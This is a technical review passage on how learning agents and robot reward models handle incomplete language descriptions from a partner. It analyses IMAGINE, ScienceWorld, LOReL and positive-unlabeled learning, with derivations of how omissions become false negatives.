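When H is 1, only the mushrooms in front of the listener count, and an instruction is best. As H grows, facts that help in patches the listener hasn't seen become more useful. The speaker picks sentences with probability proportional to exp(βU), where β sets how reliably she picks the best one.

A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker model to infer which feature values would have made the speaker say what she said. This also gives it some information about features she didn't mention. If a guide warns a beginner about blue mushrooms and says nothing about green ones, the guide probably judged the blue ones more important. When the listener doesn't know H, it infers H as well.

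In the experiment, 99 people each advised 28 imaginary tourists, choosing one sentence per tourist from a menu. Given these sentences, a literal listener earned an average of 0.79 in new patches, and a pragmatic listener that inferred H earned 0.94. Pragmatic listeners with H fixed at 1 or 4 earned less, 0.83 and 0.91, so part of the gain depends on modeling the speaker correctly. Most of the gain came from instructions rather than descriptions.

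Sumers and colleagues found that participants usually chose true descriptions even when an exaggerated one would have helped the tourist more, which gives some support to the assumption that a human partner would describe achievements precisely. They acknowledge as a limitation that their listener knows from the start what every sentence means. An agent in Playground doesn't, so at first it can't tell which of the unsaid sentences were stronger.

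### Learning only from what the partner said

An agent can also avoid interpreting silence. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) trains agents that receive a request, act, and then get a description of what they did. The agent treats the description as a request it carried out correctly, and learns to take the same actions when given that request. The method has no reward function and never labels a sentence as a failure.

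Their speaker model is a fixed probability P_T(d | x) that the teacher describes the behaviour x with the sentence d. From a starting state s₁, the agent learns to choose behaviour with probability

P(x | s₁, d) ∝ P(x | s₁) × P_T(d | x),

where P(x | s₁) is how common that behaviour is across all requests. This shows what omission does to such an agent. If the teacher mentions d with the same probability e every time the behaviour achieves it, and never otherwise, e multiplies every successful behaviour equally and cancels out. The agent needs more episodes but learns the right thing, even at e = 0.2. If the teacher says "grasp any chair" mostly when the chair is large, the factor doesn't cancel and the agent learns to go for large chairs. Selective descriptions still bias it, but they no longer turn successes into failures.

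Nguyen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, the agent followed directions through photographs of real homes. It reached the right place in 31.9% of test cases, compared with 32.0% for an agent whose teacher demonstrated the correct moves and 20.5% for the better of two agents trained on rewards. In the second, the agent edited words according to instructions such as "replace all n with c". It scored 89%, compared with 93% for the agent trained on demonstrations and 0% for the better agent trained on rewards. The agent trained on descriptions needed about 406,000 of them to reach 30% on the navigation task's validation set, while the agent trained on demonstrations needed about 45,000. Unlike LE2 and IMAGINE, it also needs the teacher after every attempt.

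Nguyen and colleagues considered human teachers too expensive and hard to reproduce, so they used language models as teachers and trained them on requests that people had written. When the agent had strayed far from the request, the teacher model kept only descriptions that would lead a simulated follower to roughly where the agent had ended up, and sometimes it returned no description. Real people might be less careful, so the results don't show how well the method would work when people leave things out.

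The word-editing task also shows how a true description can fail to match the rule the agent followed. An agent that turns "embolden" into "emboldec" may have replaced every n with c, or replaced the last letter with c. The teacher sees only the words and could give either description. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by showing the teacher several edited words at once. For an agent with a list of known goals, both descriptions would count as achieved goals, and the complement rule would mark the one the teacher didn't choose as a failure.

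*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024), a later theoretical paper, also uses a teacher who gives one sentence per attempt. The teacher labels each attempt with the instruction that best describes it, and the agent sees that instruction but not the probabilities behind the teacher's choice. This is reasonable to ask of a person, since naming one thing the agent did is easier than listing everything. Whenever more than one sentence is true, the teacher must leave some out, but this does little harm if the agent learns only from the sentence it hears.

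## Complete and selective partners in simulated experiments

An experimenter can program a simulated partner to say less and then measure what the agent learns. When Colas and colleagues did this with IMAGINE, most of their agents learned less. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite result in a text game. Its agents learned well from a partner who kept to a short list of goals, and learned nothing useful from one who named everything they had achieved. The two studies removed different things from the partner's reports, which explains most of the conflict. Neither tested an agent that hears only some of the true descriptions and records the rest as failures.

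### What IMAGINE's partner guarantees

Colas and colleagues assume that their partner is precise, exhaustive and always present, and each assumption keeps a different problem out of the classifier's data. An imprecise partner would cause false positives, an incomplete one would cause false negatives, and an absent one would leave some episodes with no description.

An incomplete report is potentially more harmful than no report. If the partner is absent, the agent can know that nobody was watching and drop the episode from the classifier's data. But if the partner says "you grasp red chair" and then stops, the agent can't tell whether the report is complete.

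A NeurIPS reviewer of Colas and colleagues' paper called these assumptions strong and asked why the study had relaxed only two of them and not precision. Colas and colleagues list less reliable feedback as future work. Another reviewer asked for a realistic case in which a person would describe what the agent did but not say whether it had reached its current goal. This matters because a partner who always commented on the current goal would never cause a false negative for that goal, however much she left out about other goals.

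### Weaker partners in Playground

Colas and colleagues compared four weaker partners, with five training runs for each. They measured the success rate on the 64 test goals, which the partner never mentions. The baseline was an agent that had the full partner but could not imagine its own goals. In the main experiments, such agents reached a success rate of 0.51 on these goals, and agents that did imagine goals reached 0.76.

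The table lists what the imagining agents achieved with each weaker partner. The middle column is calculated, assuming that the agent knows all 192 training goals and stores no labels for an episode that nobody described.

| Partner | Average labels per episode | Success on test goals |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with a 10% chance of being present | about 19 | on par with the reference agent |
| Complete for the first 10% of episodes, then absent | about 19 | significantly better than the reference agent |
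| One positive and one negative description per episode | 2 | on par with the reference agent |
| One positive and one negative description in half the episodes | 1 | on par with the reference agent |

The "on par" result is mixed, because these agents matched agents with a far more talkative partner but seem to have lost roughly the gain from imagination, which was about 0.25 in the main experiments. Five runs are also too few to rule out moderate differences. If success rates varied between runs as much as in the main experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap between two groups of five would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

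The number of labels seems to matter less than one might expect, since partners who supplied one or two labels per episode did about as well as one who supplied nineteen. A likely reason is that most of the nineteen are failures, and the agent already has plenty of those. When an episode ends with the hand on a red chair, a complete partner can say about five true sentences. A complete partner who is present a tenth of the time therefore confirms about half a success per episode. The partners who give pairs of descriptions confirm either one success or half a success per episode, so the three partners who matched the reference agent confirm successes at similar rates.

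The timing of the partner's descriptions made a difference. The sample training command in the research group's released code, flowersteam's *IMAGINE*, sets 167 epochs of 600 episodes, about 100,000 in total. In a run of that length, the partners in the first two rows each describe about 10,000 episodes. But after the first 10,000 episodes, the agent whose partner came early has 10,000 described episodes, while the other has about 1,000. The first agent can therefore train a good classifier early and practise with it for the rest of the run. Colas and colleagues compare this with children, who need less attention as they grow up.

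They also conclude that agents can learn from relatively few descriptions, which would make human partners more practical. But one positive and one negative description in half of 100,000 episodes is still 100,000 sentences, which would take a person about 140 hours to say at five seconds each.

### The partner stated the failures

In the two conditions that relaxed exhaustiveness, the partner gave a negative description as well as a positive one. When the hand ended on a red chair, the partner might have told the agent that it had grasped a red chair and had not grasped a blue cat. The agent therefore didn't need to infer a failure from the partner's silence. Colas and colleagues don't say how the agent treated the goals the partner didn't mention. It presumably left them unlabelled, since a stated failure would add almost nothing if the complement rule still applied.

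If so, every label in these conditions was correct. Even if the partner didn't mention "Grasp any chair" after the agent had grasped a chair, that goal wasn't marked as a failure. The conditions measure how well an agent learns from fewer correct labels, whereas an ordinary partner who leaves things out would give it many labels, some of them wrong. The results therefore can't support the claim that IMAGINE tolerates incomplete descriptions under the complement rule.

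Measuring that harm would require another condition, in which the partner gives one true description and the agent records every other known goal as a failure. This agent would have about a hundred times as many labels as the agent that hears one success and one failure, but most of its successes would be mislabeled as failures, as in the red-chair example. Colas and colleagues did not report such a condition.

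The 64 test goals never receive a label, so omission could harm performance on them only through the words they share with other goals. The direct damage would appear in the 192 training goals. Colas and colleagues report a success rate of 0.95 on those goals with the full partner, but they compare weaker partners only on the test goals.

### Episodes without a partner

It is also unclear what the agent did with episodes that nobody described. If an absent partner is treated as having returned an empty list, the complement rule labels every known goal a failure, including any the agent achieved. With a 10% chance of presence, nine out of ten successes on every goal would then be labeled failures. If the agent instead skipped these episodes, absence would produce no wrong labels.

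Neither the study's description nor the published pseudocode settles this. The pseudocode queries the partner for descriptions after every episode and has no branch for an absent partner. The README of the flowersteam code lists settings for the architecture, the reward function and imagination, but none for the partner's presence, and refers users to the training script for other parameters.

The results weakly favour skipping. Under the empty-list interpretation, an agent whose partner left after the first tenth of the run would have recorded only failures after that, yet these agents did best. Good performance does not prove that the labels were right, however, because IMAGINE fixes the share of successes in each training batch, which can hide a lot of mislabelling for goals that the agent rarely achieves.

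The partner in Playground gives descriptions and also arranges the scene to suit the agent's goal, so an "absent" partner could mean one that stops only the descriptions or both. If it stopped both, only about 3% of scenes would contain a red cat, and an agent with a goal involving one would waste most of its attempts. Colas and colleagues describe the study as one of social feedback, so they probably withheld only the descriptions.

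### A text game with far too many true sentences

Playground has 256 achievable goals, few enough for a partner to name every one that is true. Teodorescu and colleagues used ScienceWorld, where that is no longer practical. ScienceWorld is a text game set in a house and built around primary-school science. The agent reads descriptions of its surroundings and types commands such as "move glass cup to sink". They kept the agent in the kitchen and had it discover how to freeze and boil water. Even there, it has about 800 valid commands at each step, rising to about 1,500 as it creates new objects.

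A goal in this study is a piece of text from the game's description of the room, for example "a substance called water". The agent reaches the goal when exactly those words appear in the current description. A goal can also be an object that doesn't exist yet, which the agent then has to make. After each episode, a program acting as the partner goes through the recording of the agent and names the goals that were reached at any point. The agent adds these to the goals it can choose from and stores the recording under each of them for later practice.

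In the standard setup, the partner names only goals from a list of 14, which range from opening the freezer to making ice and steam. Teodorescu and colleagues compared an agent trained this way with one that got no descriptions and one whose partner named every goal the agent achieved, including those unrelated to water. The scores are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations. "Hard" goals require the agent to get water first.

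| Setup | Score on all 14 goals | Score on hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Partner names achieved goals from its list of 14 | 71.89 ± 16.51 | 50.52 ± 47.52 |
| No descriptions | 4.18 ± 3.28 | 0.00 |
| Partner names every achieved goal | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| List of 14, but common goals fill most of the practice | 50.29 ± 8.80 | 17.20 ± 36.44 |
| List of 14 plus 100 impossible goals | 67.71 ± 16.18 | 42.00 ± 45.17 |

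The agent without descriptions failed because it hardly ever earned a reward. It drew one of the 14 goals at random and learned only if it happened to reach that one. Teodorescu and colleagues let another agent act at random for 800,000 steps. It found water 473 times and a running sink with water in it 68 times, and never reached any of the hard goals. Only about one in 14 of those chance successes would match a randomly drawn goal. With a partner who says "you found water", the agent can learn from all of them.

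The agent without descriptions also lacked a memory organised by goal, which makes the agent practise rare goals as often as common ones. The descriptions may therefore not explain the whole difference. In the fourth row, the researchers kept the partner but let common goals dominate practice again, and the score fell from 72 to 50, still far above 4. This suggests that most of the difference probably comes from the descriptions.

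The agent with the all-naming partner discovered around 50,000 goals. Nearly any command changes something in the kitchen, and each change makes new sentences true, many of them about containers nested several deep. The agent practises by drawing goals from memory with equal probability, so it would draw one of the 14 relevant goals about once in 3,600 times. Teodorescu and colleagues attribute the failure to the recordings of relevant goals being so outnumbered that the network almost never receives a reward for them.

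The last row of the table supports this explanation and rules out one alternative, that a long list of distracting targets is harmful in itself because the agent spends its time pursuing the wrong things. An agent given 100 unreachable, made-up goals alongside the usual 14 did nearly as well as the standard agent. It used up attempts on the made-up goals, but because it never achieved them, they never took up space in its memory. The 50,000 goals did take up space, because the agent had actually achieved them.

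Teodorescu and colleagues stopped the all-naming runs at 400,000 steps, half the length of the others, so the score of zero was measured earlier in training. But the agent had made no measurable progress by then, and it seems unlikely to have caught up as more goals accumulated in its memory.

### Why a selective partner did no harm there

Teodorescu and colleagues conclude that a partner's feedback should be relevant and "not too descriptive". This doesn't necessarily count against exhaustive descriptions, because the selectivity that helped in ScienceWorld is quite different from the omission that harms an agent like IMAGINE.

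In ScienceWorld, a text match decides whether the agent has reached its goal, so the reward does not depend on what the partner says. The agent trains no classifier, so the partner's silence can't become a failure label. A literal match can still be too narrow. One goal consists of the words for an open freezer with nothing in it, so an agent that opens the freezer and puts an orange inside no longer satisfies it, though most people would agree that the freezer is open. This narrowness comes from how the researchers defined the goal, not from the partner.

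Second, the partner always leaves out the same goals. It names the 14 goals on its list every time they come true and never names the others, so the mention rate is 1 for those 14 goals and 0 for the rest. Even the complement rule would make no mistakes with this partner, because the agent only knows goals from the list, and if the partner doesn't mention one of them, the agent has not reached it. This matters for the agent's memory too. When the agent practises a goal, half of the recordings it draws are ones in which it reached the goal, according to the partner, and the others serve as contrast. The partner in the experiment never forgot to mention a goal on its list, but one that sometimes forgot to mention water could put recordings with water into the contrasting half.

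A partner can be selective about which goals it ever mentions and still be complete about those. IMAGINE's default partner also has this structure, reporting 192 goals in full and never mentioning another 64, and LE2's partner has a list of 51 goals. The three partners differ in how much of the environment their lists cover, and ScienceWorld shows that covering all of it can be a mistake when there are tens of thousands of true sentences.

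A person would probably struggle to do the same. Somebody watching the kitchen would find water more interesting than a cup inside a bowl, so she would naturally be selective in a useful way, but she would not have a fixed list of 14 sentences to check after every episode. She would probably say "you boiled the water" and leave out that the agent had turned on the stove, even if she had mentioned it the day before. Teodorescu and colleagues suggest replacing their partner with a large language model, so that goals would no longer depend on matching text. That could make the partner more flexible, but its omissions could also vary from one episode to the next, and an agent learning its rewards from such a partner would need some protection against them.

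### How the simulated partners compare

Other researchers have built similar partners for agents that follow instructions. According to Colas and colleagues, *ACTRCE* (2019) and *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used hand-written programs to describe what the agent did, while *Self-Educated Language Agent with Hindsight Experience Replay for Instruction Following* (2019) trained a generator to produce the descriptions. A trained generator can omit things that a hand-written program would include, so it is a somewhat better stand-in for a person.

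The table shows how the partners discussed so far relate to false negatives. It lists the variants of IMAGINE and ScienceWorld separately because they differ in this respect.

| Partner | Names every true goal on its list? | Where do failures come from? | Is the reward learned? | Did anyone measure missed successes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LE2 | Yes, 51 goals | Known goals the partner didn't name | Yes | Only as part of F1 |
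| IMAGINE, default | Yes, 192 goals | Known goals the partner didn't name | Yes | Only as part of F1 |
| IMAGINE, partner often absent | Yes, when present | Same when present, otherwise unclear | Yes | Not reported |
| IMAGINE, one positive and one negative | No | The partner states one | Yes | Not reported |
| ScienceWorld, list of 14 | Yes | Text match | No | Does not arise |
| ScienceWorld, all goals | Yes | Text match | No | Does not arise |
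| Nguyen and colleagues' teacher | No | The agent uses none | No reward function | Does not arise |

In the rows where the agent learns its reward and infers failures from silence, the partner gave complete descriptions whenever it was present. In the one row where the agent learns its reward from an incomplete partner, the partner supplied the failures itself. No row combines a learned reward with incomplete reports and inferred failures, which is the combination a human partner would most likely create. Later agents such as those in *SAC-GLAM* and *HERAKLES* don't fill this gap because they don't learn their rewards from a partner.

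The last column shows a separate weakness. Lair and colleagues report a nearly perfect F1 score for LE2's classifier by the end of training. Colas and colleagues also used F1, on episodes they collected separately with a trained policy, and they warn that the scores may not reflect how accurate the classifier was while it was learning alongside the agent. Even an accurate F1 score would not show which kind of error the classifier makes. A classifier that misses a third of all successes but never reports a false one scores 0.8, though it withholds reward the agent has earned. A classifier that catches every success but is wrong in a third of the cases where it reports one also scores 0.8, though it rewards the agent for goals it has not reached.

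## Choosing negative examples and balancing the training batch

IMAGINE fixes the share of successes in each batch used to train its classifier, instead of keeping the proportions found in the stored labels. This changes how much an omission in the partner's descriptions affects the reward. Some goals regain the reward that the earlier calculation, with its output of 0.2 for a chair in the hand, treated as lost, while others lose reward they would otherwise have kept.

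### IMAGINE's training schedule

Colas and colleagues update the classifier every 1,200 episodes. In that time, an agent that knows all 192 training goals collects about 230,000 new labels, one per goal per episode, but an update uses at most 100 batches of 512 examples. Every batch contains each known goal at least once, and 20% of the examples for each goal are positives, meaning final states in which the partner mentioned it. The complement rule supplies the rest, which are negatives. The 20% can hold only on average, because a batch has room for fewer than three examples of each goal. Over a full update, each goal gets about 270 examples, of which about 53 are positive. If the partner has confirmed a goal only three times, those 53 positives are copies of the same three scenes.

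The update stops early if the F1 score on held-out episodes (20% of the last 1,200) does not improve for ten rounds in a row. The partner's labels presumably serve as the answers there too, so a classifier can score well by copying the partner's omissions. If half of all chairs are large, and the partner mentions nine in ten large chairs but only one in ten small ones, a classifier that accepts only large chairs scores 0.90 on the partner's labels, while one that correctly accepts every chair scores 0.67. The stopping rule would favour the first classifier, and more held-out episodes would only make that wrong choice more certain. Detecting the mistake would require complete descriptions of a sample of episodes.

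The held-out set is also small, at 240 episodes. A goal that the agent achieves 2% of the time occurs in about five of them, and a partner with a mention rate of 0.2 confirms it in about one of those five. Losing a single goal like that would hardly change the score.

### What a fixed positive share does to the output

Without rebalancing, the output on a true success settles at the mention rate e. To see the effect of the 20%, let q be the positive share and π the achievement rate, the share of stored episodes in which the agent achieved the goal. Suppose we fill the batch by drawing at random from the episodes with each label.

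1. A negative is an episode in which the partner did not mention the goal. Bayes' rule already gave the chance that the agent achieved it anyway, which simplifies to f = π(1 − e)/(1 − πe).
2. True successes now enter the batch in two ways, as positives (a share q) and as false negatives (a share (1 − q)f). The classifier can't tell them apart, so its output on a true success is the fraction that carry the label 1:

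D = q / (q + (1 − q) × π(1 − e)/(1 − πe)).

With q = 0.2, this gives the following outputs. IMAGINE pays reward only above 0.5.

| Mention rate e | π = 2% | π = 10% | π = 30% | π = 50% | π = 90% | Without rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

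For a goal the agent rarely achieves, rebalancing almost cancels the effect of omissions. Even if the partner mentions only 20% of achievements (e = 0.2), the output is 0.94 when the agent has achieved the goal in 2% of its episodes (π = 0.02), because hardly any of the negatives can be false. As the agent improves, its failures become scarcer and missed mentions make up more of the negatives, so under these assumptions the reward for a goal can vanish because the agent has mastered it. The output drops below 0.5 once π passes about 0.29 for this partner, 0.40 for one who mentions half of all achievements, and 0.77 for one who mentions 90%.

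The right side of the last row surprised me more than the left. A partner who mentions nine in ten achievements would be good enough without rebalancing, but rebalancing lowers the output to 0.35.

The 20% rule adds positives to the batch when πe is below q and discards them when πe is above q.

Colas and colleagues do not derive any of this, and nobody seems to have measured it on a trained agent. It comes from arithmetic that assumes plenty of data and a mention rate that does not depend on the state.

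Some goals in Playground would reach the limit. Only four of the partner's 192 sentences name a chair, so a skilled agent that drew its goals evenly would hold a chair at the end of little more than 2% of its episodes, and "grasp any chair" would be safe. But 78 of the 192 sentences ask for some kind of living thing, so the same agent would achieve "grasp any living_thing" in about 41% of episodes. At e = 0.2 the output for that goal would be about 0.41, too low for a reward. The stored share, π, lags behind the agent's skill because the memory keeps the early failures. If the agent held nothing alive for the first 20,000 episodes and then succeeded at all such goals, π would pass 0.29 after about 72,000 episodes in total.

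Playground has few goals as broad as this one. LE2, which also holds positives at about 20%, has easier goals. The agent's hand ends nearly every episode either higher or lower than it began, so even an agent that moves at random could achieve "shift the hand lower" about half the time. With a forgetful partner, LE2 might never learn to reward this goal, although its decision trees need not follow the formula exactly.

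A larger positive share would help. With q = 0.5 the formula becomes D = 1/(1 + f), which stays above 0.5 as long as any of the negatives are real. But the classifier would also become more lenient. Suppose the partner is complete, the agent achieves a goal 2% of the time, and some scenes look like successes but are successes only one time in twenty. The classifier would give those scenes 0.39 at q = 0.2 but 0.72 at q = 0.5, and the agent would start collecting reward for near misses.

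### Where the negatives come from

The share of positives determines how many negatives a batch holds, but the agent also has to choose which negatives to include, and the complement rule is only one way to do so. The table uses the earlier episode with the red chair, after which the partner says only "you grasp red chair". In this example the agent knows every training goal, and the table's counts exclude the *go* goals.

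| Source of negatives | Labels from this episode | False ones | What they teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unmentioned known goals | about 180 | 4 | Every distinction, including the finest |
| Ten of those, at random | 10 | 0.2 on average | The same, more slowly |
| A description from another episode | 1 | about 1 in 50, more if the partner often uses broad sentences | Which words go with which scenes |
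| The first frame of the episode | about 180 | 0 | Only that an empty hand holds nothing |
| Goals that the description rules out | 131 | 0 | Types and colours |
| A failure that the partner states | 1 | 0 if the partner is precise | Depends on the partner's choice |

Keeping only a random subset of the unmentioned goals as negatives helps an agent that does not rebalance its batches, even though the subset contains the same proportion of false labels as the full set. If the agent keeps a random share r of these goals, the output on a true success becomes e/(e + (1 − e)r). With e = 0.2, keeping five goals out of 180 raises the output from 0.2 to 0.9, and the result does not depend on how often the agent succeeds. The subset has no such effect in IMAGINE, which fixes the share of positives at 20%, so the proportion of negatives in the batch stays the same.

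Goals that the description rules out look like the best negative examples, but the agent would have to learn which goals exclude each other from the same incomplete descriptions. If the partner says only one sentence per episode, the agent never hears two goals described together, so every pair would look like a contradiction. The hand holds one object at a time, so "grasp red chair" does exclude 131 of the other *grasp* goals, but it doesn't exclude the four broader ones. It is also compatible with the *grow* goals, since the agent could have fed a cat before picking up the chair.

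### Borrowing instructions from other episodes

Most robot reward models have no list of known goals to subtract from, so they get negatives by pairing a recording with another recording's instruction. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) used this method to train LOReL in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*. LOReL is a classifier that takes the first image of an episode, a later image and a command, and outputs whether the change between the images fulfils the command. They acknowledge that some of these negatives are false, because two different commands can describe the same task, but report that the classifier still learned a useful reward.

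Their counts of what people wrote allow a rough estimate of how many negatives were false. For each episode, two paid workers watched a robot arm at a desk and each wrote a command for what it had done. After filtering, 1,600 episodes remained, or about 3,200 commands if each kept both. The 25 most common commands include "open the drawer", written 55 times, and variants such as "open the left drawer", "open right drawer" and "open drawer", written 367 times in total. The robot had opened a drawer in all of those episodes too, so about 12% of the negatives for "open the drawer" would be false.

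The same counts give a mention rate for real people, which the simulated partners could not provide. Of these 422 commands, 55 (13%) used the words "open the drawer", and about 80% said which drawer. Naming a specific drawer produces false negatives for the broader goal. The 13% rate is probably a little high, because the counts come from a list of the 25 most common phrasings.

LOReL could tolerate some false negatives. Nair and colleagues train it on balanced batches of positives, borrowed negatives and reversed episodes. If the three are equal in number and 12% of the borrowed negatives are false, the output on a true success is still about 0.9. LOReL also doesn't apply a threshold to the score. It imagines the results of many action sequences and carries out the one with the highest score, so lowering the scores of all successes equally would do no harm.

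Nair and colleagues tested negatives borrowed from other episodes in simulation. A program labelled 50,000 episodes of random movement by listing every object that had moved, in shuffled order and joined by "and". The lists were complete, but an episode labelled "open drawer and move black mug left" could still serve as a negative for "open drawer". The robot succeeded in 56% of trials with these negatives and 27% without them. Nair and colleagues did not test a version with the false negatives removed, so the experiment does not show how much they lowered the success rate.

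*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much larger collection, training a reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. To make a negative, it draws two recordings, requiring only that their instructions differ, then pairs the instruction from one with the video from the other and sets the progress to zero throughout. In a collection this varied, two random instructions will seldom both be true of one video, so the risk of false negatives is probably small. But many of these negatives must also be easy, since a video of a kitchen doesn't fit an instruction about a workbench whatever the robot does.

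Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) use harder negatives in *RoboReward*. They keep the video fixed and change the command, both to tasks that the robot failed to do and to near misses. They call this the inverse of hindsight relabelling, because it turns successes into failures. A near miss is more informative than an unrelated instruction, but it is also more likely to be true of the video by accident, and people verified only the test set, not the training set. These errors may matter less because the model predicts progress on a scale from 1 to 5, so a doubtful example can get a middling score instead of counting as a complete failure.

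*RynnValue* (2026) also trains on mismatched instructions, but masks those pairs out of its progress-estimation loss because the original task's completion point doesn't apply to a different instruction. The model learns to recognise the mismatch through its language output.

### Reversed episodes

Reversing a recording gives a negative example without a second instruction. LOReL does this by swapping the first and last images, so an opened drawer becomes a closed one. In simulation, success was 56% with the reversed examples and 55% without them. On the real robot, with far fewer episodes, success fell from 66% to 36% when Nair and colleagues left them out. The whole drop came from the three tasks that moved something, the two drawers and a stapler. Success on the two reaching tasks did not change, though with ten trials per task only large differences mean much.

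A reversed episode can still satisfy the instruction. If the robot moves a stapler across the desk, the reversed recording also shows a stapler moving, so a negative label is wrong for "move the stapler". Success on that task still rose from 0% to 50% when the training included reversed examples. These examples may have taught the classifier to rely on what changed rather than on which objects were present, which is one reason Nair and colleagues give for using them.

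*ReWiND* (2025) reverses only the end of a recording. If a video of a robot picking up a cup runs backwards from the moment of the grasp, the robot appears to drop the cup, and the model learns to lower the reward as the cup goes down. Liang and colleagues use the same technique. These negatives are more useful than an empty first frame because they resemble failures that a learning robot will produce. But they can't teach the model the difference between a chair and a sofa, because the object stays the same.

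### Avoiding negatives that are too similar

The most instructive negatives resemble successes, which makes them hard to tell from false negatives. In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) argue that counting every relabelled pair as a failure would add "systematic label noise", since different instructions can share the same movements. They train a reward model for robots from successful demonstrations alone, and borrow an instruction only if its similarity to the original falls between two limits. Above the upper limit, the borrowed instruction may well be true of the demonstration, and below the lower one, it is too easy to reject. When they replace both the instruction and the action, they treat the result as unlabeled rather than wrong.

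Their tests support this only in part. They measured success in simulated tasks that differed from the training tasks, with 100 trials for each setting. On the four sets where the task itself changed, the robot succeeded in 31% of trials on average without borrowed negatives, and in 36% with them and a term that discouraged overconfident scores. Adding the unlabeled pairs raised this to 41%. On the four sets where objects had moved, adding the unlabeled pairs lowered success from 41% to 38%. No version counted those pairs as failures, so the comparison shows the effect of adding the data but not how much the false labels would have hurt.

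After the description "you grasp red chair", the upper limit would discard the false negative "grasp any chair", but it would also discard "grasp blue chair", which is a real failure and one of the best examples for learning what "red" means.

### The same problem with images and captions

False negatives occur on a larger scale when researchers train models on images and text. In contrastive training, a model learns to give matching pairs, such as a photo and its caption, similar codes, and to push the codes of other pairs apart. The other pairs usually come at random from the whole collection. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020) points out that some of these pairs will contain two examples of the same class. With ten equally common classes, one random negative in ten is false, and a system that uses 65,536 negatives at a time would push an image away from about 6,500 others in its class.

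Photo caption datasets are incomplete in the same way as a partner's descriptions. A caption written for one photo of a dog on a beach is true of many others, but the data record only the original pair. To correct this for MS COCO, *ECCV Caption* (2022) collected more matches between its photos and captions, which both machines and people verified. Without these extra matches, a model is penalized for retrieving a correct caption that was written for a different photo, just as an agent in IMAGINE would be for grasping a chair that nobody mentioned.

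The correction in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* does not try to find the false negatives. If a share ρ of the collection belongs to the same class as an example, the real negatives follow the distribution

(all data − ρ × data of the same class) / (1 − ρ).

The method estimates the first term from random examples and the second from known positives, then subtracts the second from the first. It uses a single value of ρ, set by hand. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) lets ρ vary between examples, since some captions fit far more images than others.

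Correcting for false negatives matters more when the negatives are hard, since some examples are similar to the original because they match it. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) compared random negatives with ones chosen for their similarity to the original, each with and without the correction, on the image collection STL10. Hard negatives with the correction gave the most accurate classifier, while hard negatives alone and the correction alone did about as well as each other.

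A learning agent would need the version in which ρ varies by goal. The skilled agent in Playground ends about 41% of its episodes holding a living thing and about 1% holding a red chair, so any single value of ρ would be badly wrong for one of those goals. These shares also change as the agent learns, unlike those for a fixed set of photos, so the agent would have to keep estimating them from a partner's incomplete descriptions.

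## Treating unmentioned goals as unlabeled

The negatives described so far, whether from the complement rule, another episode or a reversed recording, all enter the training batch as 0. An agent could instead train on the state-goal pairs its partner mentioned as successes, and treat all other pairs as a mixture of successes and failures in unknown proportions. This is positive-unlabeled learning, which has a long history in fields where nobody records negatives. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) gives the example of medical records, where patients with a diagnosis have the disease but patients without one may or may not have it.

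The methods work on one goal at a time, and each requires either the mention rate e or the achievement rate π. If the partner mentions a goal in a share m of all stored episodes, then π = m/e, a relation that *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives in its own notation. The agent can measure m but not e or π. If it hears "grasp any chair" after 2% of its episodes, it may be achieving the goal 10% of the time with a partner who mentions one success in five, or 40% of the time with a partner who mentions one in twenty.

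### Dividing by the mention rate

As shown earlier, a classifier trained on mentioned against unmentioned pairs outputs e on a true success, so the simplest correction is to divide its output by e, which brings it back to 1. For a state that is a success with probability 0.5, the raw output is 0.5e and the corrected one is 0.5, so the usual threshold works again. Lowering the threshold on the raw output from 0.5 to 0.5e has the same effect.

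Elkan and Noto offer three ways to estimate e from held-out data. The agent can average the classifier's scores over the mentioned pairs, divide the sum of those scores by the sum over all pairs, or take the highest score of any pair. They recommend the average, because the maximum depends on a single example and the ratio's denominator adds noise.

They also give a second method, which changes the training data instead of the output. It puts each unmentioned pair into the batch twice, once as a success with weight w and once as a failure with weight 1 − w, where

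w = ((1 − e)/e) × p/(1 − p)

and p is the raw output for that pair. For an unmentioned red chair with p = e = 0.2, w is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the pair counts fully as a success. For a blue cat, with p = 0, it counts fully as a failure. Elkan and Noto tested both methods on protein records, where a manual check had found 348 true members among 4,906 unlabeled ones. They report that both beat the best earlier method.

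The average-score estimate assumes that the features of every labeled example leave no doubt that the example is positive, as *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) observes. This is a weakness early in training. If the classifier can't yet tell a chair from anything else, it outputs the overall mention frequency for every state, say 0.02. The average over the mentioned pairs is then also 0.02, and the agent uses this as e. Dividing by it gives 1 for every state, so the agent would reward itself for "grasp any chair" whatever it did. The agent should probably not apply the correction until the classifier gives mentioned pairs clearly higher scores than the rest.

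IMAGINE's batches need one more step, because fixing the positive share at q = 0.2 moves the output away from e. If D is the output after rebalanced training, the odds without rebalancing are

p/(1 − p) = D/(1 − D) × (1 − q)/q × m/(1 − m).

In the earlier case, the partner has e = 0.2 and the agent achieves the goal half the time, so D = 0.36 and m = 0.1. The right side is 0.5625 × 4 × 0.111 = 0.25, which gives p = 0.2. Dividing p by e gives 1. This step uses only quantities the agent can count.

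### A training loss without confirmed failures

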